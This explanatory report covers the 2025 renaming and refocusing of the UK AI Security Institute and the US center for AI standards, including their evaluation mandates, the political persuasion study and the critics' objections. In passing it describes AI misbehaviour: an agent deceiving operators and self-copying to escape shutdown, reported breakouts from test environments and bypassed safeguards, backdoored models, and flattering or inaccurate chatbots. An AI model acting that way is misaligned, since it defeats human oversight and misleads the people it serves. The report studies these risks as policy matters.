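# The renaming and refocusing of the UK and US AI safety institutes in 2025

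## What were the two institutes set up to do?

The AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in the United States are government bodies that examine the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities. Each began in the first days of November 2023 as an "AI Safety Institute". Britain replaced "safety" with "security" in February 2025. The Trump administration dropped "safety" from the American name in June 2025 and changed the name again in autumn 2026. People disagree about how much the work changed along with the names.

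### Frontier AI and its risks

Both institutes deal with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The UK institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), acknowledged that the term was contested and gave a working definition that covered the cutting edge of the technology. The UK institute's scope also included narrow systems, which do one specific task, if their potential for harm was high.

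In that paper, an evaluation is a systematic assessment of a system's safety-relevant properties. A pre-deployment evaluation takes place before the developer releases the model. Outside testers get access and might, for example, try to make the model help with a cyber-attack. They note which safeguards fail and how competent the help is, and report back while the developer can still fix problems. Timing matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because nobody can recall them after release. The result of an evaluation is usually a measurement. For example, the AI Security Institute compared the hacking skills of models already on the market and found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier.

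The severe harms that such tests look for are mostly misuse and loss of control. Misuse is harm that people do deliberately with an AI system, for example by getting a chatbot to fill the gaps in their knowledge of how to make a chemical weapon. Loss of control means that a system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it, and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. An example would be an agent (a model that carries out tasks with little supervision) that deceived its operators and copied itself to another server to escape a shutdown.

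In 2023 the second risk was largely hypothetical. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) called it the most unlikely but extreme case and told the public not to lose sleep over it. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee later reported in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that AI agents had broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. By then, ministers had begun to explore whether Britain's cyber-security legislation should deal with loss of control, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

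Some harms can occur without an attacker or an AI system escaping human control. For example, a chatbot may give biased advice, or large numbers of realistic fakes may make people distrust true information. British officials called these societal harms, and their place in the institute's work later became one of the main points of contention.

### The British institute

The British institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. It was named after the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* gave it the job of helping the country "build and adopt" safe AI, so its brief combined safety with industrial goals. In June the technology investor Ian Hogarth became its chair, reporting directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. The UK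 government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* gave safety research a more prominent place than the April announcement had.

The UK government renamed the team the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September 2023. Ministers explained in the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023) that the new name acknowledged the team's role in evaluating risks to public safety and global security. In a progress report of the same day, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said, for example, that AI that writes software nearly as well as people do could increase cyber threats, and that AI that models biology well could make biological threats worse. Well before "security" was added to the institute's name, the taskforce's advisory board included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser, alongside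 AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano.

Sunak announced the institute on 26 October, a week before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. He argued that only the companies were testing their own models, that nobody should rely on them "marking their own homework", and that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute on 2 November, the summit's closing day, with Hogarth still as chair. On paper, the institute's brief was narrower and more focused on safety than the Taskforce's. The research team moved to the institute, while the work of finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening the country's AI capabilities stayed in the science department.

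The founding paper gave it the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. It had three functions to begin with: evaluating advanced systems, doing and funding basic safety research, and passing information between governments, companies, academics and the public. For the evaluations, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set out four areas of interest:

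- Dual-use capabilities, meaning abilities that malicious people could turn to harm, in cyber-crime, biology, chemistry, weapons acquisition, persuasion and large-scale disinformation.
- Societal impacts, including psychological effects, privacy harms, manipulation, biased outputs, systemic discrimination and damage to democracy and trust in institutions.
- System safety and security, which meant attacking a model's safeguards to find out where they fail.
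- Loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive its operators, replicate itself, adapt to human attempts to intervene, or help build more powerful systems.

The AI Safety Institute was also meant to address societal harms. By early 2024, when it reported that pre-deployment testing had begun, it had recruited Chris Summerfield, an Oxford professor of cognitive neuroscience, to lead research on societal impacts.

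The list is a slightly awkward standard for judging later changes, though, because its headings overlap. Persuasion counts as a dual-use capability when a propagandist exploits it and as a societal impact when it is widespread in society, so an institute could drop the second heading and still study much the same behaviour. The list was also provisional, since the department wrote that early evaluations would "likely" cover these areas and left the institute free to adjust its activities within its mission.

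The founding paper defined AI safety as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI of almost any type, deliberate or accidental, including psychological, social and economic ones. It defined AI security much more narrowly, as protecting AI systems themselves from attackers who would disrupt, damage or steal them. The technology secretary told a House of Lords committee in a letter, Donelan's *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023), that both were in scope. An institute for AI security in the 2023 sense would have guarded models against theft and sabotage but would not have covered bioweapons or loss of control. The institute now uses the word more broadly, since its published programme covers risks to national security and public safety as well as research on the alignment and control of AI systems.

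### The American institute

The U.S. Department of Commerce announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was attending the Bletchley summit. The announcement, *At the Direction of President Biden, Department of Commerce to Establish U.S* (2023), placed the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's standards agency. The institute was to help the department carry out duties under the executive order on AI that President Biden had signed that week.

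The US institute was to help develop standards for making AI models safe and secure, for testing them, and for telling whether content is genuine or made by AI. It was also to provide test environments where researchers could study emerging risks and address "known impacts", and to work with its British counterpart. The department singled out evaluation of the most advanced models as a particular purpose, but it described the risks in general terms and gave far less detail than the British paper. The day after the announcement, NIST (2023) called for participants in a consortium of outside organisations, which it described as a core element of the institute. In February 2024, NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* named Elizabeth Kelly as the first director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer.

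The U.S. Department of Commerce gave a fuller statement of the institute's purpose on 21 May 2024, when it released the institute's strategic vision. The institute's stated aims were to advance the science of AI safety and to facilitate "safe and responsible AI innovation". These aims were based on the principles that beneficial AI depends on AI safety and that AI safety depends on science. The accompanying press release included the line "Safety fosters innovation".

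Standards and innovation, which both appear in the institute's 2025 name, were therefore already part of its official purpose under Biden, as was national security. In November 2024 the institute became chair of a taskforce that included the defense, energy and homeland security departments, among others, and tested models for nuclear, chemical, biological, cyber and military risks, as NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes. The Biden-era documents also claim that innovation depends on safety, and whether later documents keep that claim is a better test of the changes than any single word in the name.

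The US institute's position was also insecure, because a new administration could revise the presidential order and the department decision that created it.

### Powers that neither body had

Neither institute was a regulator. According to its founding paper, the British institute would not determine regulation, certify any system as safe or take responsibility for release decisions. Its evaluations were not pass-or-fail tests.

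The institute also could not make a company hand over a model. The leading developers had promised the Taskforce priority access, and the government wrote that it would "seek" the same for the institute. Sunak defended the lack of compulsion on principle, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something not yet fully understood. But at the end of the summit, he said that binding requirements would probably prove necessary, according to Bracknell News' *AI Safety Institute will make UK global hub, Rishi Sunak says*.

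The American arrangement was similar. The Commerce Department's list of tasks includes standards, guidelines and test environments, but not licensing or inspection. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), leading companies voluntarily shared details of their models with the institute under Biden. The center's current mandate, on the page for NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still relies on voluntary agreements with developers.

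Voluntary access has let the British institute find dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment evaluations, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. They also warn that the institute's access to unreleased models has come under threat because it depends on the companies' goodwill. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee similarly concluded that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor any action when the government's assessment of a model differs from the company's. The government has started to address this with a clause, tabled in October 2026, that would let it inspect AI companies and test their systems, according to Smith (2026) in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*.

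Neither institute ever had the power to compel developers, so the two governments did not take such a power away when they renamed and refocused the institutes in 2025.

### The chain of names

| From | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Foundation Model Taskforce | |
| 7 September 2023 | Frontier AI Taskforce | |
| 1 November 2023 | | US AI Safety Institute (announced) |
| 2 November 2023 | AI Safety Institute (AISI) | |
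| February 2025 | AI Security Institute (AISI) | |
| 3 June 2025 | | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| Autumn 2026 | | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gives the date of the first American change. The exact date of the second is less clear. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order titled "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", and federal agencies began to change their vocabulary. A NASA explainer, Friesen's *What is Super Intelligence?* (2024), now carries a notice about the change. By 8 November ABC News was describing CAISI as the center's name "until recently", and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) shows the new name in official use later that month. "Super intelligence"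 here is the president's preferred term for artificial intelligence in general. The center's mandate covers ordinary commercial systems and is not limited to hypothetical machines that outthink people.

The abbreviation "AISI" causes more confusion. It has stood for the British AI Safety Institute, for the same body after it was renamed the AI Security Institute, and for the US AI Safety Institute, whose own officials used it freely. On a 2024 page that it updated in May 2026, NIST still states that "AISI" became CAISI in June 2025. This applies only to the American institute, since the British one has kept the abbreviation throughout. It is safest to reserve AISI for the British institute, and to call the American body "the US institute" up to June 2025 and "the US center" from then on.

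## What did the UK change in February 2025, and why?

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that took office in July 2024, renamed the UK institute on 14 February 2025. He announced the change in a speech to the Munich Security Conference, published as *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. His department issued a press release the same day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. On 24 February Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, and made a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025). The four texts share whole passages but differ on whether the institute's work was changing at all, and on whether it would still study AI systems that escape human control.

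### What Kyle added

The main addition was a criminal misuse team, working jointly with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The institute's four original areas of interest had included cyber-crime, but not fraud or child sexual abuse. The new team was to cover both, and the UK government said the team's work would include AI-generated images of child abuse.

Five months later, the AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* advertised for someone to lead the work. The institute's main published result on fraud is Mai, Gausen and colleagues' *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (February 2026). They worked with police and policy experts to write long conversations that imitate the stages of a real crime. The conversations covered romance scams, impersonation of a chief executive and identity theft, and the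 team ran about 20,000 evaluations on 14 models, according to MLex's *UK testing finds text-based AI models offer little help for fraud, cybercrime* (2026). Current models gave minimal practical help, but open-weight models retrained to remove their safeguards gave substantially more. Splitting a criminal request into innocent-looking questions worked better than asking outright. The tests covered only text, so they did not address Kyle's leading example in Munich, a live deepfake video call that thieves used to steal $25 million.

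The AI Security Institute's work on child sexual abuse material went beyond research. Making such images is illegal in Britain in every context, so developers could not directly test whether their models would produce them. The institute's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* describes how it helped shape legislation that lets the government authorise such tests under strict conditions. In December 2025, the institute and Thorn, a child safety organisation, published a safety protocol for developers and model-hosting sites.

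Kyle also tied the institute more closely to defence and intelligence. It would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, to assess the scientific abilities of frontier models, and would draw on the National Cyber Security Centre. The institute already had a link to intelligence, as a director of GCHQ had sat on its advisory board since 2023.

The remaining addition was an instruction to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had already put open-source systems in scope at the founding, so the new emphasis was on nationality. Kyle had begun his speech with the surprise caused by DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. He praised American companies for taking security seriously, then said that Britain had to scrutinise all models regardless of jurisdiction.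 He named no country, but he almost certainly meant China. He also told the conference that the government could not discuss the results publicly and would share them with allies, whereas the founding paper had promised to share findings with the public where appropriate. The institute has since published some such results, including a joint assessment with the US center of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

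### "Won't change"

In the press release, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". A few paragraphs earlier, his department had written that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* contrasted the two statements.

Kyle's assurance misdescribed the mandate. The 2023 list of societal impacts included biased outputs and systemic discrimination, and the founding paper suggested a research project on detecting bias in training data. When Rishi Sunak's government launched the institute, it promised to explore "all the risks" and gave bias and misinformation as examples of social harms.

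It was much closer to the truth as a description of the staff's daily work. The AI Security Institute keeps a dated list of its posts, and no title from before the renaming mentions bias. Its big evaluation report of May 2024 covered cyber, chemical and biological abilities, agents and safeguards. The closest it came to social research was a survey on whether people want AI to seem human and a call for proposals on "systemic" safety, with grants of up to £200,000 each. According to Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, that work did extend to bias. The institute had invited proposals on subjects such as AI that reinforces social biases in transport or emergency services, but it had no large programme on bias for Kyle to cancel.

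Kyle was inconsistent about whether the institute's approach to bias had changed. In the letter of 24 February, he wrote that the institute "will not focus on" bias, which suggests a decision about the future. In a written statement the same day, he told Parliament that its work "doesn't centre on" deciding what counts as bias, and that the new name reflected priorities the team had always had. By that account, the institute had dropped nothing. "Doesn't centre on" would also leave room for some limited work on bias.

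It is odder that Kyle ruled out work on freedom of speech. None of the four areas in the institute's founding paper concerned it, unless one counts disinformation and trust in institutions.

### Risks from "the models themselves"

Every danger listed in the press release involves a person who builds a weapon, hacks a network, defrauds a victim or abuses a child. The release does not mention loss of control. Meyer concluded that the institute no longer appeared to be looking at the potential for "AI running amok", and asked its chair, Ian Hogarth, why.

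In his speech that day, however, Kyle said that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control. In stronger terms than most ministers had used, he said that losing control of advanced systems, especially artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most mental tasks), would be catastrophic and "must be avoided at all costs".

Kyle's letter to Onwurah was calmer but made a similar argument. As he had in Munich, he cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report, a review of the science led by Yoshua Bengio. He wrote that risks might come not only from malicious people but "from the models themselves", and that the government must not ignore them. He repeated the passage in the written statement, adding that the institute would be "critical to this mission". Neither text mentions artificial general intelligence. Still, loss of control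 remained part of the institute's brief, and journalists who thought it had been dropped were relying on an incomplete press release.

### Did research on social harms stop?

In May 2025 the AI Security Institute published its priorities in *Our Research Agenda*. Comparing the agenda with the founding list and Kyle's announcements shows which subjects the institute kept after the February change.

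| Founding paper, 2023 | The four texts, February 2025 | Research agenda, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attacks, chemistry and biology | Central | Cyber misuse; dual-use science |
| Cyber-crime | Widened to fraud and child abuse | Criminal misuse |
| Persuasion, manipulation | Not named | Human influence |
| Wider effects on society and democracy | Not named | Societal resilience; human influence |
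| Bias and discrimination | Excluded | Not among the risk domains |
| Safeguards | Kept | Safeguard analysis |
| Loss of control | Kept, but missing from the press release | Autonomous systems; control; alignment |

The surprise is societal resilience, which the AI Security Institute described as a new activity for 2025. It takes in people's overreliance on AI, instability in markets where AI agents interact, job losses and the mass spread of AI-generated content. So three months after a renaming that many people took as the end of such research, the institute was starting more of it. (The boundaries are loose. It files its fraud study under societal resilience too.)

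By its own list, the institute went on to announce 20 systemic safety grants in April 2025, run a pilot study of AI and workers' productivity with the government's Future of Work Unit, and publish papers in 2026 on chatbots that flatter their users and on whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked. Bias also reappeared as a reason for research. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) was motivated by the worry that biased or invented answers could mislead voters. It found that chatbots raised people's political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet did.

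No title on the list up to October 2026, however, refers to discrimination against groups of people. Titles are weak evidence about what a paper measures, but the absence of any such title over 20 months suggests that the exclusion held for discrimination. It did not spread to social harms in general.

### The persuasion study

The most substantial test of how far the exclusion reached is a study of political persuasion, which concerns both democracy and speech. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports three experiments on adults in the UK between December 2024 and May 2025. The experiments involved 42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once, which brought the total participant count to 76,977.

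Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten messages with one of 19 language models, then rated their agreement again. The researchers had told the model to argue for a fixed position on one of 707 issues and assigned it one of eight approaches, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values or supplying facts and evidence. They measured persuasion as the difference in average final ratings between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

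Model size affected persuasion less than many people had feared. The researchers estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power adds about 1.6 percentage points of persuasion. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be equally large, differed by 3.5 points because the company had refined them differently after the main training run. Tailoring arguments to the individual, the technique behind the Cambridge Analytica scare, added less than half a point. Telling models to supply information worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be persuasive.

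Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a separate model to predict which of a dozen or more draft replies would shift a person's opinion most, and had the chatbot send that one. They used this method to make a small open-weight model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and anyone with modest resources could do the same.

The models were less accurate when they were more persuasive. The team extracted 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations and had an AI system with web search rate them, after comparing a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when the model was told to use information, and 78% when it was given other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and approach moved opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people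 who had initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate. However, the false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion, because when the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more convincing.

These effects are large, and in a follow-up with GPT-4o, around two-fifths of the shift remained after a month. But the participants were paid volunteers, and the average conversation lasted nine minutes. It is unclear how many people would choose to argue about politics with a chatbot for that long.

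The institute's study of how conversational AI can change political opinions began ten weeks before the renaming, so its existence alone proves little about the new priorities. But its third experiment used a version of GPT-4o dated 27 March 2025, so the institute continued the work afterwards. The technology department paid for the research, according to *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2025), and *Science* published it on 4 December 2025. Whatever Kyle meant by freedom of speech, he did not stop the institute from studying political argument. The institute could also defend the topic on security grounds, because a hostile state could use the same techniques, but that defence would not cover its studies of flattery and office productivity.

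### The critics and the question of bias

The fullest objection on the day of the announcement came from Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London body that studies the effects of data and AI on society. Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes his statement at length. Birtwistle welcomed action on crime but was "deeply concerned" that the government had cut bias from the AI Security Institute's scope, and he feared that it would neglect the effects of AI on inequality, jobs and the environment. He pointed out that the International AI Safety Report treats bias, discrimination and privacy violations as well-established harms. Kyle had cited the same report in Munich for the more speculative risk that models themselves become dangerous.

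The later research partly addresses Birtwistle's fear about jobs, but not his fear about bias. He told The Independent that AI had already caused scandals over bias in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and that inaction could turn the public against the technology. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact objected in the same article that if a government took no interest in what data trains AI models, the largest internet platforms would decide instead.

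Khlaaf (2025), the chief AI scientist of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, raised a different concern, about the new partnership with the defence laboratory. She argued that frontier models have security flaws of their own, and that an adversary may be able to extract the sensitive data used to train a military model. She welcomed signs that the institute might investigate this, but warned against superficial checks that would clear such systems for defence use "under the banner of security". She called for evaluations by people insulated from partnerships with industry, which would be awkward for the institute because it needs the companies' consent to test their models before release.

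Meyer asked the government who would now monitor bias, but had received no reply by the time his article appeared. Kyle answered the question in the letter of 24 February, writing that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for bias and discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance (methods for checking that organisations adopt AI safely and responsibly).

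This shows that the government had not abandoned the subject, but it only partly answers the critics. Kyle describes one programme as helping people to develop remedies and the other as concerning the adoption of AI across the economy. Neither description includes testing frontier models for bias before release, which the 2023 plan had made possible and which an institute with early access was unusually well placed to do.

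### Why did the government do it?

Kyle justified the change by saying it matched what the public would expect of such a body, but he cited no polling in any of the four texts. Birtwistle said the narrower focus was "out of step with what the public wants and expects", but the statement that Say quotes contains no figures either. Kyle's argument has some force because voters might well object to government scientists ruling on what counts as bias, though measuring whether a model treats groups differently is not the same as deciding what people may say.

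Hogarth instead presented the change as continuity, saying in the press release that the institute's focus "from the start has been on security". The tests it had published by then mostly support this, as does the presence of intelligence officials on his advisory board, but the official plans do not. The UK government's early account of the institute's methods, *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, lists societal impacts as one of three key risk areas, alongside misuse and autonomous systems. Continuity also doesn't explain why the government renamed the institute that particular week.

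Growth policy is a better documented explanation. The press release promises in its title to "unleash growth" and argues that a stronger institute will raise public confidence in AI and so speed up its adoption. In Munich, Kyle assured companies that the institute's testing was not a barrier to the market. The day before, he had signed an agreement with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides would explore how AI could improve citizens' access to public services, and Anthropic would share data on how people use AI in the economy. Anthropic would also continue its research with the institute on security risks. The memorandum is not legally binding.

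Anthropic benefited from its relationship with the department, which later chose it to help build an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, starting with help for jobseekers. This is uncomfortable for anyone who shares Khlaaf's concern about independence, because the government was becoming a customer of a company whose models its institute tests. But there is no sign that Anthropic asked for the new name or for the exclusion of bias. Kyle signed a similar agreement with OpenAI (2025) that July without changing the institute. The economic argument wasn't new either, as the 2023 paper had already claimed that safer AI would be more widely adopted.

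Some advocates of growth were disappointed by the change. In ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours faster AI adoption, complained that the government was focusing even more on narrow risks. She would have preferred an "AI Solutions Institute" that spread good practice in using AI.

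The remaining explanation is American influence. Meyer argued that Britain was closely following President Trump, and the timing lends this some support. Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI within days of taking office. In the week of the renaming, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, where Vice President JD Vance said that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Kyle then dropped "safety" from the institute's name, praised American companies and disowned bias and speech, the two subjects on which the new administration was most combative.

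All of this evidence is circumstantial. No British document gives American opinion as a reason, and Kyle's warning about losing control of AI did not fit the spirit of Vance's speech. Nor was Britain copying an American name, since the US institute kept "safety" in its title until June. But the Washington explanation does help explain why the minister announced that the institute would stay out of freedom of speech. A minister concerned only with growth, or with confirming what the institute already did, had little reason to say so. The announcement makes more sense as reassurance to people who suspected that "AI safety" was a cover for censorship, the most powerful of whom were in the White House in February 2025. Most likely, the government wanted a body that served its growth plans, had already been drifting towards security work, and chose the timing and some of the wording with the Americans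 in mind.

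## What did the US change in June 2025, and how did it come about?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed "safety" from the American institute's name on 3 June 2025, almost sixteen weeks after Kyle had done the same in Britain. Unlike Kyle, he restated the institute's whole job as a list of six tasks, which makes the new mandate fairly easy to compare with the old one. Much of the list comes from what the Trump administration said and did in its first weeks.

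### From January to June

In its 2024 platform, quoted in The National (2026), the Republican Party promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous executive order" on AI and instead support AI development "rooted in free speech and human flourishing". Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, along with dozens of other Biden measures. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025). It made American dominance in AI the aim of policy, required officials to find and undo anything done under Biden's order that stood in the way, and gave them 180 days to write an action plan. Trump later treated the two steps as one, writing in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that he had used the second order to revoke his predecessor's "attempt to paralyze this industry".

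Neither order abolished the US institute, but its purpose had been to help the Commerce Department carry out Biden's instructions, which no longer applied.

Vice President JD Vance presented the new attitude abroad on 11 February, at the AI summit in Paris. The US institute was absent, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). Vance said that he had come to talk about opportunity, and that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". He didn't dismiss every safety concern, but he warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He criticised European rules on online platforms and data protection, and said the United States would not accept foreign governments putting more pressure on its technology companies. He also told countries to be wary of cheap technology from authoritarian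 states. Lutnick later turned the complaints about foreign rules and authoritarian technology into tasks for the center.

In early March NIST sent a revised research agreement to the institute's consortium of outside organisations. Wired reported that month that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and had asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". NIST had also cut passages encouraging work on discrimination by models based on race, gender, age or wealth, and on tools for tracing where a piece of content came from.

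"Human flourishing" also appears in Trump's January order and in the party platform, so NIST probably took its wording from the political leadership. The agreement covered joint projects, so it did not stop members from studying fairness on their own. NIST did not rename the consortium itself until May 2026, when it said it would "continue some of its previous work", according to The National.

On 29 May 2025 Axios reported that the administration intended to keep "safety" in the institute's name by calling it the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. Someone who had seen an early draft of the press release told Axios that the responsibilities were largely the same as before, including the international ones. Two days before the report, Lutnick had told an awards ceremony that companies wanted somewhere to ask "Is this a safe model?", and added that "we're not going to regulate it", according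 to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. On 3 June he announced the name Center for AI Standards and Innovation instead. If Axios's source was right, officials had decided to keep a testing body before they decided to avoid the word "safety", so dropping it is poor evidence of what they wanted the body to do.

### The six tasks

In a combative statement released by the U.S. Department of Commerce, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators. In the next sentence, he promised that AI systems would "remain secure to our national security standards". Carvao (2025), writing the next day, called this "somewhat contradictory".

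It is also hard to tell which limits Lutnick meant. The US institute could not regulate or censor anything, and the standards it helped to write were voluntary. He may have been thinking of its work on labelling AI-made content. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* reports that Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, described this work as a focus in March 2024.

The tasks themselves are more sober.

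| Task in the June 2025 statement | Compared with the earlier mandate |
|---|---|
| Develop guidelines to measure and improve the security of AI systems, and help industry to write voluntary standards | Continues, but narrows from safety and security to security |
| Make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security | Continues, but narrows to a focus on "demonstrable risks" |
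| Assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition | Continues for American systems; the rest is new |
| Look for security flaws, backdoors and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems | New |
| Develop and carry out evaluations with the defense, energy and homeland security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies | Continues |
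| Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology, and ensure American dominance of international AI standards | Reverses the earlier emphasis on cooperation |

The voluntary agreements began under Biden, when OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to work with the institute on evaluations. The institute had also been coordinating with other agencies since November 2024, as chair of a taskforce on national security testing. In March 2026, NIST (2026) still listed the center as the taskforce's chair, with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health among the members.

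The work on standards changed more. The department had originally wanted standards for making models safe and secure, and for telling whether content was genuine, but Lutnick kept only those for security. In his statement, the word "safety" appears only in the institute's old name.

He also made the center industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government for testing commercial AI. When NIST (2025) summarised the reform in slides for its advisory committee a week later, it mentioned this role but left out the national security evaluations, the adversaries and the foreign regulation. NIST's leaders, or at least the people who made the slides, apparently saw the new center primarily as a service to companies.

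### "Demonstrable risks"

The center's evaluations are to "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Lutnick did not define "demonstrable", although much of the center's scope depends on the definition.

It could mean a risk that a test can show. For example, a tester can ask a model to find an exploitable flaw in a program and check whether the exploit works, but no comparable test can show that chatbots are reducing trust in elections. On this reading, the center stopped working on diffuse social harms and kept most of the work of a body that tests frontier models.

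A stricter official could take "demonstrable" to mean a risk that somebody has already demonstrated. This would undermine testing models before their release, which is meant to find and demonstrate dangers that nobody has seen yet. If the center had to wait for a demonstration, it would depend on companies, foreign institutes and criminals to provide one.

The looser reading fits the wording better, because "such as" introduces examples rather than a closed list and "focus on" is weaker than "limit to". The restriction is also defensible, since a small agency can't study everything and a sceptical minister or company will find results that an outsider can reproduce more persuasive than forecasts. Still, anyone who dislikes a line of research on future dangers can easily cite the phrase against it.

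Lutnick's examples leave out nuclear and radiological weapons, although the taskforce covered them. This may be because the center leads only unclassified evaluations, and much of what a tester would need to know about nuclear weapons is classified.

### Adversaries' systems

A third of the list concerns other countries' AI, which the 2023 founding announcement did not single out. Lutnick did not name an adversary, but within two months the White House made clear that it mainly meant China.

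Part of this is ordinary security work. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes a model behave differently, for example by writing insecure code when a prompt mentions a particular organisation. A business that downloads a foreign open-weight model is unlikely to find one on its own. A government laboratory with time, computing power and access to intelligence has a better chance, and its warning would reach every potential user.

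Measuring the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition is market and strategic analysis. It would be useful to a trade negotiator even if every Chinese model were safe.

Lutnick created a conflict of interest by asking the same body to secure American dominance of AI standards and to grade the products of America's rivals. A finding that a Chinese model is insecure may be correct, but it also helps American companies sell theirs. The obvious remedy is to test American models in the same way and publish the comparison. The statement allows this, since its introduction refers to threats in systems "developed in the U.S. and abroad", but Lutnick asked the body to look for covert behaviour only in adversaries' systems. Kyle had told the British institute to test models wherever they came from, which was more even-handed, at least on paper.

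The China work has helped the center politically. A Senate letter about the center from Senator Budd's office (2026) cites its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and its research on security vulnerabilities.

### Foreign regulation

The duty to resist foreign regulation is the clearest break with the Biden years. Nextgov described it as a new international focus. The US institute had also supported American business abroad to some extent, by talking to allied governments about a level playing field for companies. But its aim was a common approach to testing and standards, whereas Lutnick wanted the center to help keep other governments from imposing their rules on American products.

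He named no government here either. The European Union was the most likely target, because its AI Act would start imposing duties on makers of general-purpose models that August. In Paris, Vance had already attacked other European rules.

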